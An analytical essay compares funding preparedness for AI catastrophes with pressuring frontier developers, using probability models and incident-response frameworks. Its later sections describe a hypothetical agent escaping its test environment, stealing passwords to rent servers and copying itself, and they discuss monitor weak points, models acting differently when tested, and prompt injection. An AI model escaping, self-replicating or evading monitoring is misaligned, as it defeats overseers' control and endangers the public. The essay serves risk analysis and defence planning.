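# Preparing for AI catastrophes or pressing developers to be more careful: how the two strategies compare

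## What are the two strategies, and where does each act?

Advanced AI systems could do harm on a very large scale, either because people misuse them or because they escape human control. People who want to lower that risk have two broad strategies. *Preparedness* means getting society ready to detect, contain and recover from harm by AI systems, without trying to change which systems AI companies build. *Pressure* means action by outsiders or employees that penalizes those companies for carelessness, through publicity, staff, customers, investors, courts or law.

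Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend on the risk of AI catastrophes and is choosing between two groups that both look competent. One wants to write response plans for an AI-run cyberattack on hospitals and power grids, and to rehearse them with the people who would carry them out. The other wants to hire investigators and lawyers to watch the leading AI companies, publicise the safety promises they break and back employees who object from inside. An official with ten new posts to fill faces much the same choice, between incident responders and inspectors.

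The sum is realistic. Liron Shapira, in a post headed *URGENT*, advertised a 2026 grant round of $20 million to $40 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the early Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn finances. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* relayed an offer from Coefficient Giving, another large funder, of up to $20 million to build a single AI safety organisation. Tallinn separates "restrictive" efforts, such as liability laws and speed limits on training runs, from "constructive" ones, which aim to make AI go well given that it may be coming regardless. This division differs from the one between preparing for catastrophes and pressing developers to be more careful. Under it, a global off switch counts as restrictive and automatic shutdown in the hardware as constructive, and Shapira concedes that the two kinds can look a lot alike.

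### Basic terms

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples.

An *AI catastrophe* is harm from AI on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or the collapse of vital systems such as power and food supply. Some people set a lower threshold, including the Federation of American Scientists, which in *Scaling AI Safely* counted any "devastating consequences for vast numbers of people". A wave of automated fraud that emptied millions of savings accounts might meet that threshold but would not meet the stricter one.

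*Misuse* means people using an AI system to do harm, for example in a biological or cyber attack. *Loss of control* is harder to define. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by a large international team, defines it as a scenario in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report has a separate entry for *passive* loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens, even though no system escapes. Other writers define the concept differently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition in the AI literature and little help from other safety-critical industries.

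An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its developer has published its parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer cannot take it back after releasing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. That lag gives a rough idea of the *adaptation buffer*, the time people have to build defences between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability.

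A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which precautions apply at which level of capability. Most use an if-then form, in which the company commits to taking certain precautions before releasing a model if the model has a certain capability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

### Four steps to a catastrophe

A catastrophe has to pass through four steps. A developer builds a dangerous system. Harm begins. The harm spreads. The harm becomes irreversible.

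A biological catastrophe, for example, could happen in several steps. A company trains a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the model reaches the public. Someone uses it to make a pathogen and releases it in a city. Infections spread across borders. Eventually so many people die, or so many institutions fail, that society never fully recovers. Stopping the process at any step prevents the catastrophe, though a great many people may still die if it is stopped late.

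Pressure acts on the first step. A developer under pressure might test the model for longer, guard it better against theft, release it with stronger safeguards or decide not to train it. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks companies give way partly because many of their people want to do the right thing and partly because they fear losing staff who conclude that the company is not doing so.

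Preparedness covers the rest of the chain, starting before any harm occurs. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, one of the measures on the Singapore list, can prevent harm even after a dangerous model is out. Once harm has begun, the task is *containment*, which means stopping an incident from spreading. Recovery plans, spare capacity and other measures then help keep a disaster from becoming permanent. These stages are commonly grouped into three *defence layers* (prevention, response and resilience), and preparedness acts in all three.

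Both strategies work indirectly. A campaigner can only raise the odds that OpenAI installs a safeguard, and the safeguard then has to work. Someone who writes a response plan is in a similar position, because a hospital or ministry has to adopt the plan and remember to use it when a catastrophe happens.

### Modifying capabilities and adapting to them

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest academic version of this contrast. It describes a causal chain of five stages: development, diffusion (the system becomes available to users), use, initial harm and impact. *Capability-modifying* interventions act on development and diffusion by changing what AI can do or who can get hold of it. *Adaptation* acts on the other three stages. The paper defines it as reducing the expected harm while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how far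 they have spread.

Adaptation comes in three forms. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly. Defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. Remedy limits the damage when an attempt does succeed. The worked example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages tailored to particular people to get into a company's systems.

| Stage | What happens | What could interrupt it |
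|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer trains a model that writes convincing messages | Train the model to refuse such requests |
| Diffusion | Criminals gain access to the model | Offer it only through the developer's own servers and cut off abusers |
| Use | A criminal automates messages to staff at an arms manufacturer | *Avoidance:* make staff names and contact details hard to find; make punishment credible |
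| Initial harm | An employee falls for one, and the criminal reaches secret files | *Defence:* train staff, flag suspect emails, let few people open sensitive files and only with a colleague's approval |
| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies the weapon or learns its weaknesses | *Remedy:* plant false documents among the real ones; give experts reasons not to work for the buyer |

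The first of the four steps combines development and diffusion, and the second combines use and initial harm. "Impact" covers both how far harm spreads and whether it becomes irreversible. This distinction matters little for phishing but a good deal for catastrophes, because a society can recover from some very widespread harms.

Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation is needed because the number of developers who would have to prevent harm keeps growing. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to an estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Some developers release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from other models. Restrictions also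 block legitimate uses. A model that refuses to discuss virology hinders students and vaccine researchers as well as terrorists.

This is a good argument against relying on developers alone, but a weaker one against pressing them to be more careful. Bernardi and colleagues accept that measures aimed at the most capable systems of the day may stay feasible, and the best-known companies build those systems. Pressing developers becomes difficult when the same capabilities spread to those with no reputation to lose.

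Their contrast between adaptation and capability modification also differs from the foundation's choice between preparedness and pressure. Adaptation is nearly the same as preparedness, but modifying a capability is a precaution, and pressure is one way of getting somebody to take it. Developers take some precautions without being pressured, and pressure sometimes has no effect.

Bernardi and colleagues' other relevant example, loss of control, fits the framework less well. They imagine institutions handing over more and more decisions to AI because it seems efficient, until nobody can oversee the results. For avoidance, regulators could limit automation in high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy. Defence would include human sign-off and rigorous audits. As a remedy, agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical posts, much as antitrust agencies break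 up harmful corporate arrangements. These measures all address passive loss of control, and would give an official very little help if a system had copied itself onto rented servers overnight. The defence measures also include investment in making AI systems act as people wish even where people cannot supervise them. That surely means changing the systems themselves, which the paper's own definition rules out. However, Bernardi and colleagues offer these examples as an aid to brainstorming and make no claim for the merits of any particular measure.

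They draw an analogy with climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also build flood defences; the OECD estimates that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. A companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, adds the example of road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing, and the essay credits seatbelts, airbags, crumple zones, speed limits and new attitudes to drink-driving. This example supports pressure on developers at least as well as it supports adaptation, because manufacturers had to build the seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones into their cars, and the essay itself notes that complaints about car safety peaked in 1965.

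### OpenAI's "Preparedness Framework"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a safety framework that describes how the company tracks and prepares for capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. Despite its name, it has little to do with preparing society.

The Federation of American Scientists traces the label to 2023. That September, the evaluation group now called METR described the idea of a "Responsible Scaling Policy", after helping Anthropic write one. OpenAI published a similar document under a new name in December. The Federation preferred OpenAI's term, arguing that "responsible scaling" presupposes that scaling will go ahead. Under the first version of OpenAI's document, the company would deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. These rules govern what to build and release,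 so they belong to the first step of the chain.

In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety framework. A grant that helped make the new version stricter would support the strategy of pressing developers to be more careful.

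### Borderline cases

In most cases, a measure counts as preparedness if it would still help even if every developer built and released exactly what it would have anyway. If it helps only by changing what developers do, it is a goal of the pressure strategy.

Incident-reporting laws pass the test and also change what developers do. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers should identify, respond to and report. Bernardi and colleagues recommend incident reporting so that society can learn what it must adapt to. Wiblin values it as a check on companies, and he attacks a draft federal bill from Anthropic partly because it would bar states from requiring such reports. Which strategy a report serves depends largely on who reads it and when. A prompt, confidential report helps a response team prepare, while one published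 six months later is mostly useful for pressing the developer through embarrassment.

A developer's own response plan is also hard to assign to one strategy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes overlapping protections, some of which prevent harm while others limit its consequences or alert staff so that they can step in. Limiting consequences is preparedness, but only OpenAI can shut down OpenAI's servers. An outside funder who wants a better shutdown plan there has to persuade the company to adopt one, so for the foundation this work counts as pressure. Changing many product decisions also requires pressure. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) points out that companies selling AI agents choose the default level of autonomy and the safeguards, and so make society more or less vulnerable before any emergency planner gets involved.

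Some rules combine the two strategies by pressing developers to pay for defences. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to give AI companies incentives to supply defensive AI, such as systems that find and fix software flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. Whether such a rule also makes developers more careful depends on its design. Bernardi and colleagues observe that a penalty is imposed after the harm but acts beforehand, as a deterrent. A levy that rose with the danger of a company's models could deter in the same way, while a flat fee would fund defences without changing the company's incentive to be careful.

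A call to prepare can be part of the pressure strategy. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development (reprinted in full in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. But the tools they requested would be used to restrain developers, so the request belongs with pressure, at the first step.

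### The next dollar

Few people propose using only one of the two strategies. Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a complement to capability modification. Casper and colleagues argue for both preparedness and pressure in the same document. They made societal resilience a fourth pillar of their research agenda because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers will not adopt those methods without stronger incentives and accountability.

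So the useful comparison is of *marginal value*, meaning how much the next unit of money or work would reduce risk, rather than the average reduction so far. Marginal and average value can differ greatly. One response plan for a national power grid may be worth a great deal and a fifth very little, and the same is true of investigators.

Advocates of each strategy tend to present theirs as the neglected one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says that discussion of AI safety has focused almost entirely on prevention and alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), and argues that resilience is more tractable than slowing AI development or solving alignment. That may be true, but those are two of the hardest goals, and people pressing developers often ask for less, such as longer testing, tighter security or an honest incident report. Wiblin thinks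 that pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort behind it. Both strategies may be neglected, since alignment research could account for most spending on "prevention" and leave pressure as short of money as preparedness. The foundation therefore needs to compare how much risk each applicant would remove with the $10 million, rather than which field is smaller.

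## How can the two be compared on one scale?

A hospital response plan and a team of investigators are very different, so the foundation needs a common scale to compare them. The obvious one is the probability of catastrophe. Nobody can measure it precisely, but the foundation can still use a simple model to find which guesses its choice depends on and how wrong they can be before the choice changes.

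### Three layers, multiplied

Three Oxford researchers published a model of this sort in 2020. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, ask what would have to go wrong for a risk to kill everyone. It would have to get past all three defence layers. They write *c* for the chance that a risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* for the chance that it then gets past response and becomes global, and *e* for the chance that it then gets past resilience and ends in extinction. The probability of extinction, *p*, is the product:

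*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

If prevention fails 20% of the time, and response and resilience each fail half the time, then *p* is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. Halving any one of the three factors lowers *p* to 2.5%, and in general the same proportional cut to any factor lowers *p* by the same amount.

Equal cuts in percentage points can reduce *p* by different amounts. Taking ten points off *c* halves it and leaves *p* at 2.5%, while taking ten points off *g* leaves *p* at 4%. So if a group promises to lower a failure rate by ten points, a funder also needs to know the starting rate. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking how many times the available money could halve each factor.

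Pressure affects *c*, while preparedness mostly affects *g* and *e*, with DNA screening as an exception. If pressure could cut *c* by a fifth and preparedness could cut *g* by a fifth for the same price, the two would be equally good uses of the foundation's money.

A factor close to 100% may be very hard to halve. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a large asteroid. People could prevent the impact by scanning the sky and deflecting the asteroid, or build resilience by securing food supplies for the years afterwards. But an impact would do global damage almost at once, so *g* is close to 1 and money spent on response would be wasted. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would put that money into prevention and resilience instead.

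This advice needs care, since a failure rate near 100% can mean either that nothing could work or that nobody has tried. Asteroids are an example of the first. It is less clear which explanation applies to an AI system that has escaped control. That depends on evidence about which hazards people can contain.

### Why invest in all three layers?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to spend significantly on every layer, because spending on each has diminishing returns. The first million spent on response buys the cheap improvements, and after a while another million would do more good in prevention or resilience.

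This requires each layer to have a decent chance of stopping the risk, which is why the asteroid planner skips response. It also requires a fairly large total budget, since a small one may run out while there are still cheap improvements to make to the best layer.

The argument for a mixed portfolio applies to the combined spending of all funders. If others have already paid for most of the cheap work in one layer, a foundation with $10 million can put all of it into another layer and still contribute to defence in depth. A single funder can therefore learn little from the argument until it knows what the others are paying for.

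There is also a serious objection to the recommendation, which is that it counts only extinction. In the example above, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe, a 10% chance of a global one and a 5% chance of extinction. Here is what halving each factor would avoid, in percentage points:

| Factor halved | Catastrophe | Global catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* (prevention) | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
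| *g* (response) | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| *e* (resilience) | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

Prevention, response and resilience are equally good at avoiding extinction, but prevention also avoids smaller disasters, which are more likely. If the costs are equal, people who care about those disasters have a reason to favour prevention over the other two, and response over resilience.

How much this matters depends on one's ethics. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that on many moral views extinction would be far worse than the deaths it involved, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. On such a view the extra numbers in the table's first row matter little. But most officials answer to people alive now, and an AI catastrophe in the sense used here includes mass death well short of extinction. For them the objection is sound. It favours pressure and DNA screening, because both act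 only on *c*.

### Making the loss less likely or making it smaller

In economics, *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) makes a related distinction between two ways to deal with a risk besides buying insurance. *Self-protection* lowers the chance of a loss, while *self-insurance* makes the loss smaller if it happens. For example, driving slowly is mainly self-protection and wearing a seatbelt is self-insurance. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the same terms to countries and their security.

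Pressure is roughly self-protection and preparedness is roughly self-insurance, but the label depends on what counts as the loss. Suppose a response team shuts down a rogue system within an hour. This is self-insurance if the loss is any harm from AI, because the team has made the harm smaller, but self-protection if the loss is a global catastrophe, because the team has made one less likely. In the three-layer model, the loss is extinction, which either happens or does not, so everything counts as self-protection.

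The distinction matters to anyone who dislikes risk. Imagine a 10% chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people, an expected toll of 10 million. Halving the chance (self-protection) or halving the toll (self-insurance) would lower the expected toll to 5 million. The first leaves a 5% chance of 100 million deaths, and the second leaves a 10% chance of 50 million. Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, explain that a risk-averse person should prefer the second because it narrows the spread of outcomes more for the same improvement in the average. The last dollar spent on self-protection therefore has to cut the chance by a larger percentage than the last dollar spent on self-insurance cuts the toll. Otherwise, it would have been better spent on self-insurance.

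This gives preparedness a small advantage where it limits the size of a disaster, but the argument may not apply to a foundation. Ehrlich and Yin model people who protect their own income and health, while a foundation that counts every life equally has no obvious reason to be risk-averse about lives. They also derive a result that favours prevention, which is that preventive care does more than remedial care to control expected losses from illness. That result describes how a person would divide spending when both kinds of care work well, so it isn't evidence that prevention works better against AI.

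Another of their results is easier to apply here. When market insurance is held fixed, self-protection and self-insurance are substitutes, so a person who does more of one has less reason to do the other. Preparedness and pressure are substitutes in the same way, as a worked example shows.

### An invented example with two hazards

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues model one risk at a time and do not say how to divide money between risks, although they note that the model extends easily to several. Choosing between preparedness and pressure requires that extension, because the same grant may have very different effects on misuse and loss of control.

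This example uses invented figures. Misuse has a 10% chance of starting a potential catastrophe over some period, and response then fails 30% of the time. (Here "response" covers everything that happens after the start, including recovery.) Loss of control has a 5% chance of starting one, and response then fails 95% of the time. The gap between the two failure rates is a guess, but work by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues gives some support for its direction. They class an engineered pandemic as a cascading risk, which grows in many steps and so gives people many chances to intervene, and an AI agent that turns on humanity as a risk that could grow in very few steps.

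The risk from misuse is then 3% and the risk from loss of control is 4.75%, which makes 7.75% in total. (Adding them counts twice the small chance that both happen. If the two are independent, that overstates the total by about 0.14 points.)

The foundation can make one of two grants of the same size. The preparedness grant cuts the chance that the response fails from 30% to 15% for misuse, and from 95% to 93% for loss of control. The pressure grant makes misuse and loss of control each a fifth less likely to start.

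| | Misuse | Loss of control | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither grant | 10% × 30% = 3% | 5% × 95% = 4.75% | 7.75% | |
| Preparedness | 10% × 15% = 1.5% | 5% × 93% = 4.65% | 6.15% | 1.6 points |
| Pressure | 8% × 30% = 2.4% | 4% × 95% = 3.8% | 6.2% | 1.55 points |
| Both | 8% × 15% = 1.2% | 4% × 93% = 3.72% | 4.92% | 2.83 points |

Preparedness saves slightly more than pressure, 1.6 points against 1.55. Almost all of the saving from preparedness (1.5 points) is in misuse, while most of the saving from pressure (0.95 points) is in loss of control.

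The two grants together save 2.83 points, less than the 3.15 they would save if their separate savings simply added up. The missing 0.32 is a fifth of the 1.6 points that the response teams would save on their own, because pressure has already prevented a fifth of the incidents they would have handled. The two strategies have *diminishing joint returns* in the sense that each removes some of the risk that the other would have removed.

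Even so, funding both strategies can be better than funding one of them twice. Suppose the foundation has paid for preparedness and then finds another $10 million. A second preparedness grant would save 0.85 points if it again halved the failure rate for misuse, to 7.5%, and took another two points off the rate for loss of control. The pressure grant would save 1.23 points, which is less than the 1.55 it would have saved on its own but clearly more than the second preparedness grant would save.

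If the foundation starts with pressure, the decision is much closer, because another cut of a fifth would save 1.24 points and preparedness would save 1.28. The case for switching can therefore be strong or negligible depending on which strategy came first, even if the available projects don't get any worse.

### Which numbers decide the result?

The two strategies nearly tie in the example, so a small error in the foundation's estimate of a 5% starting chance of loss of control could change which one comes out ahead. Pressure overtakes preparedness once that chance passes about 5.3%, and nobody can estimate it precisely enough to distinguish 5.3% from 5%. If the chance is 10%, pressure saves 2.5 points and preparedness only 1.7.

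Here is what happens when other inputs change one at a time:

| What changes | Preparedness saves | Pressure saves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.6 points | 1.55 points |
| Loss of control is twice as likely to start (10%) | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Misuse is twice as likely to start (20%) | 3.1 | 2.15 |
| Preparedness cuts the failure rate for loss of control to 85% instead of 93% | 2.0 | 1.55 |
| Preparedness cuts the failure rate for misuse only to 25% | 0.6 | 1.55 |
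| Pressure cuts the starting chances by a tenth instead of a fifth | 1.6 | 0.78 |

Pressure cuts every starting chance by 20%, so it removes 20% of the total risk, however large the total is and however it divides between the hazards. Preparedness removes about half of the misuse risk and very little else. Misuse makes up 39% of the total, so halving it removes a little over 19%. The small improvement on loss of control adds 1.3 percentage points, which brings preparedness to 20.6%. If loss of control is twice as likely as assumed, misuse makes up only 24% of the total and preparedness removes less than 14%.

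So a funder who accepts the model can mostly ignore the overall level of risk. Two funders who disagree widely about how likely catastrophe is should make the same choice between these two grants if they agree on the proportions, though they may well disagree about whether to fund either. The funder has to estimate the share of the risk that comes from hazards people can contain, how much the failure rate for those hazards would fall with better preparation, and how much the chances of a hazard arising would fall with pressure on developers.

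The estimate for pressure has to account for the chance that a campaign fails. In this model, a 40% probability of halving the chance that a catastrophe starts is worth the same as a certain cut of a fifth, so the funder can multiply the size of the cut by the probability of success. The estimate also has to account for risk that may move to rival developers, which can make a large improvement at one company a small one overall.

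The cut could also differ between the two hazards. If most misuse involved open-weight models from developers with no reputation to protect, pressure might lower the starting chance of misuse by only 5%. The pressure grant would then save 1.1 points instead of 1.55.

The preparedness estimate is also simplified. It counts only what preparedness does after harm has started, which understates its value. A grant that also paid for DNA screening, cutting the starting chance of misuse by a tenth, would save 1.75 points instead of 1.6.

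Cost matters as much as any of these factors. The example assumes that both grants cost the same. If improving the response cost $20 million and the campaign cost $10 million, the campaign would save nearly twice as much per dollar.

### Where multiplication goes wrong

Each factor in the formula after the first is the probability that a layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. Multiplying these probabilities is always valid, but people make mistakes when they estimate each layer's probability separately, or change one and assume that the others stay the same.

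Layers often fail together because they share a cause. In the first example, *c* was 20% and *g* and *e* were 50% each. Suppose those figures for *c* and *g* are averages over two equally likely situations. In a well-governed world, prevention fails 10% of the time and response 20%. In a badly governed one, the figures are 30% and 80%. Catastrophes then happen mostly in the badly governed world, where response is weak, so the true probability of extinction is 6.5% instead of 5%. An expert who estimated the response layer by thinking about ordinary conditions would miss this increase.

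One disaster can also disable the defences against the next. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had sent extra planes there, and the congestion ruled out the usual precaution of keeping taxiing planes away from those taking off. They also warn against keeping the contingency plan for a power cut on a computer. Similarly, a team responding to an AI attack might be unable to coordinate because the attacker has taken down its network.

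Work on one layer can also change another, a limitation that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge. They note that making people more blameworthy for creating or hiding risks should help prevention but often leads them to conceal problems. Suppose that, in the two-hazard example, pressure led developers to hide early signs of misuse, which raised the failure rate of response from 30% to 35%. Pressure would then save 0.2 points on misuse instead of 0.6.

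The effect can also run in the other direction. In a passage that the blog Healthcare Economist quotes, Ehrlich and Becker expected market insurance to discourage self-protection where insurers cannot observe it. Developers might likewise be less careful if they thought somebody else would deal with the damage.

The benefit of pressure also depends on which incidents it prevents. In the example, pressure lowers the starting chance of misuse from 10% to 8%, which lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.6 points. This assumes that the prevented incidents are typical, and they may not be. If better safeguards stop only clumsy criminals, whose attacks the authorities would have contained anyway, the risk of catastrophe from misuse stays at 3%. If the safeguards instead stop the most capable attackers, pressure could lower that risk by up to the full two points. A funder who knows only that a safeguard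 blocks a fifth of attempts can't tell which of these is closer to the truth.

Finally, the example treats a catastrophe as something that either happens or does not, which can understate the value of preparedness because harm varies in size. Suppose a pandemic kills tens of millions of people despite the response, but vaccines arrive early enough to save a third of those who would otherwise have died. Under the example's method, those vaccines would have zero value because they did not change the probability of catastrophe. Reducing harm in this way is self-insurance in Ehrlich and Becker's sense, and a comparison of probabilities alone leaves it out.

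It can also understate the value of pressure. Contained incidents still do harm, and pressure prevents some of them outright. The two hazards also may not be equally bad. If an uncontained loss of control were ten times as bad as an uncontained misuse catastrophe, the two strategies in the original example would no longer be nearly tied. If one uncontained misuse catastrophe counts as one unit of harm, preparedness would prevent 2.5 units for every hundred such periods and pressure would prevent 10.1. A funder who thinks loss of control would be permanent and a pandemic would not should expect a gap at least that large, unless responses to loss of control can be made to work much more often than the invented figures assume.

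## What does preparedness work produce, and how would a response run?

The two-hazard example assumed that responses to loss of control fail 95% of the time. Nobody knows the real figure, but going through a response step by step shows where it would likely fail and what a preparedness grant could fix.

Such a grant pays for monitoring software, written procedures, emergency contact lists, legal powers drafted in advance, spare equipment and rehearsals. Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. On a Friday night the agent gets out of its test environment, uses stolen passwords to rent servers from two cloud companies, one of them abroad, and copies itself onto those servers. People then have to notice the escape, decide that it is an emergency, stop the agent from spreading, delete every copy and repair the damage.

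### Three frameworks

Researchers have published several frameworks for incidents like this one, and the three main ones cover different stages. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, concentrates on detection, escalation and containment. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher, covers containment through recovery, but not detection or verification. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation company Apollo Research, deals mostly with the time before an incident.

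They also define loss of control differently. Somani and colleagues include any situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. Stix and colleagues grade events by severity and by how hard they are to interrupt. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain and does too little economic damage to meet the threshold US agencies use for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. The Friday-night escape would be a deviation if the cloud companies deleted the agent by Saturday, and bounded loss of control if the agent disabled a country's payment systems for a month.

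Gruetzemacher plans only for catastrophic cases and divides them by whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". The first kind needs a response plan. No response would restore control in the second kind, so preparation means changing infrastructure beforehand to make control recoverable.

A narrow definition keeps planners focused on the worst cases, but it is hard to use at the start of an incident. An agent that has just escaped may look much the same whether it will soon be gone or will cause a disaster. The people on duty therefore need a broad definition, even if ministers need a narrow one.

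Stix and colleagues' own advice would apply weeks before the escape. They recommend looking at an AI system's deployment context (what people use it for, and where), its affordances (what it can reach) and its permissions (what it may do without asking). The developer in the example would have asked whether the agent needed internet access and, if so, limited it to a few sites. Stix and colleagues chose these three factors because researchers understand too little about which capabilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. Getting a developer to follow this advice is part of the pressure strategy, but a hospital or electricity company can follow it without help when it installs its own AI system.

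### Detection

The developer would probably notice the escape first, because it runs the agent and holds the logs. On 16 October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the cyber-defence agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review, the agencies advise developers to monitor the model, the software that runs it, the host machine and the network. They also advise developers to set "canaries" to catch agents that have left their permitted area, keep the logs out of the agents' reach, and attack their own monitors to find weak points.

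The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction that compromise the operator's limits on its task or the measures that preserve human oversight. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

This definition sets a much lower bar than loss of control. A significant payment that an agent made without authorisation would count even if staff reversed it within a minute. The low bar helps detection, since developers can learn from small incidents that do little harm. The word "uninstructed" is harder to apply. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them (prompt injection), the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, and the event falls outside the definition.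 Investigators may need days to find out whether that happened, so the first steps of the response should be the same in either case.

Detection has several gaps. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs. Detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside validation, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. Open-weight models may run with no monitoring at all. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop said ordinary security tools may miss changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by an agent. They wanted records of the model's reasoning as well as its network traffic.

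Victims may be late to learn that an agent has broken into their systems. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, objects that the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test agents. The organisations that agents broke into in 2026, he says, were doing neither. He wants potential victims to monitor the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts, and to keep their own logs, because an agent cannot easily alter records on a system it doesn't control. He has a commercial interest in this advice, but the guidance does leave a gap for victims. It tells developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised, which helps only if the developer knows about the breach. By his account, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach.

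Gruetzemacher is less worried about detection, suggesting that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect than lesser ones and that a response should still work when detection is poor. The first point is plausible for an AI system already disrupting power stations, but by then it may be too late for less drastic responses. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

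Poor detection can also lead to overreaction. Japan's AI Safety Institute assumes that "incidents are inevitable" and warns that responders who cannot see how far an incident has spread may suspend many more systems than necessary.

### Declaration

Someone then has to decide whether the escape is an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach across developers' safety frameworks. They recommend that developers set up and practise escalation procedures, and that governments consider making reporting mandatory.

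Some governments have already set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares them. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for safety incidents. The European Union's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

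Even 24 hours is a long time if the agent can copy itself in minutes. A report also does not settle who has the authority to act. A legal deadline may matter most for slower incidents, or for warning other developers whose agents could do the same thing.

The United States has a scale for declaring cyber emergencies. The Associated Press' *Citing cyber 'revolution,' Obama issues attack response plan* (2016) reported that President Obama set six levels of severity, with a high-level federal response from level three (orange) upwards. Level five (black) is an "imminent threat" to critical infrastructure, government stability or American lives. The scale grades incidents by their effects, so an escaped agent about to bring down the power grid could presumably qualify as black whether or not a person was directing it. The agent would be easiest to stop earlier, while it was quietly renting servers,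 but it would not qualify as black at that stage.

The plan attached to the scale dates from 2016, before today's AI agents. CISA released an update, *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update Public Comment Draft* (2024), for public comment in December 2024, with a final deadline of 14 February 2025. The update is marked "pre-decisional" on its cover, with a warning that it does not represent the government's final position. In November 2026 Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek news report based on *Newsweek* interviews, still described the update as a draft. Headlines about a US plan for a "black" attack therefore refer to the 2016 plan and an update from before the 2026 incidents.

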